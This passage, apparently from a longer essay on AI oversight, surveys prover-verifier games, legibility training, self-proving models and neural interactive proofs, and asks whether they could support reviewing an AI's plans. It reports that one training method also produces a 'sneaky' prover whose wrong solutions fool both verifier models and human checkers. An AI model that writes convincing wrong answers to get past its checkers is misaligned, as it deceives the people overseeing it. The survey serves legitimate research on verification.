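In the experiments so far, nobody trained the adviser to give checkable answers. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed Prover-Verifier Games, in which one network learns to convince a second network while the second learns to judge correctly. They studied when the game's stable outcomes amount to a valid proof system.

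Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models that solve grade-school maths problems. The training repeats three steps:

1. A small verifier model learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier also accepts.

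As training went on, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions under a time limit. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. So the method produces honest solutions that are easier to check and, as a by-product, a prover that is better at fooling people. A reviewer who can't tell which prover wrote a solution may not be better off.

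Training a model to be checkable can also make it less accurate, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The training was stable, and the rewritten solutions were easier to follow without a loss of accuracy. The method has not yet been tested with people. A planner could work the same way, with a separate model writing the justification, as long as the justification stays faithful to the plan.

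In both cases the prover writes a text and the verifier reads it without asking questions. The training produces better static certificates but does not test the effect of asking questions.

Self-Proving Models, by Noga Amit and colleagues, comes closer to the theory. The verifier is a fixed program, and the model learns to produce answers with proofs that the program accepts. In their demonstration, the model finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 60 it might answer 12 and add the numbers 3 and −4. The program checks that 12 divides both and that 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. Any common divisor of 84 and 60 must also divide 12, so none can be larger. No model can get a wrong answer past this check, however it was trained. The researchers use test cases to measure how often the model proves its right answers.

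*Neural Interactive Proofs*, by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, trains the prover and the verifier together and lets them exchange messages. Its two test problems are deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels (the problem of the two renamed schedules) and deciding whether a piece of code is correct. According to Sedoc and colleagues, the trained protocols work on tasks with verifiable structure, where a known right answer can guide the training. Plans in ordinary language usually have no known right answer.

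### Which assumptions the experiments met

| Experiment | Random questions | Answers the judge can check | Fixed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues) | No | Quotations only | Yes |
| Prover-verifier simulations (Sedoc and colleagues) | No | Only from what the verifier model knows | Yes, since a changed answer doesn't count |
| Legibility training (Kirchner and colleagues) | No questions | Steps in a short calculation | Yes |
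| Self-Proving Models (greatest common divisor) | Not needed | Yes, exactly | Yes |

The experiments got good results on fixed claims, but a planner that revises its plan during a review has more freedom than a consultant, who has to defend the same answer throughout. In the first two rows, the judges asked whatever seemed worth asking and the verifier models questioned the weakest-looking statement, rather than drawing questions at random from a list. The 78% accuracy therefore measures people's judgement when they question an adviser as they see fit. It is not evidence for or against the guarantees of interactive proofs, because no procedure with such a guarantee was tested. The rewinding experiment did use random checks, but software asked the questions.

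All of these studies used questions or small problems with a known right answer, and none had anyone review a plan. The conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues discuss is a worked example, not an experiment. The research on supervising AI systems doesn't appear to include an experiment on plan review, though there may be one in a neighbouring field, such as research on software that supports managers' decisions.

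A schedule would be a good place to start, since a researcher can plant a conflict in it and know the right verdict. Half of the reviewers could question the planner freely, and the other half could roll dice to choose which requirements on a list to check. If there is one conflict among 100 requirements and each reviewer makes 20 checks, the reviewers using dice would find it at most 20% of the time. The comparison could show whether an experienced organiser's hunches do better.
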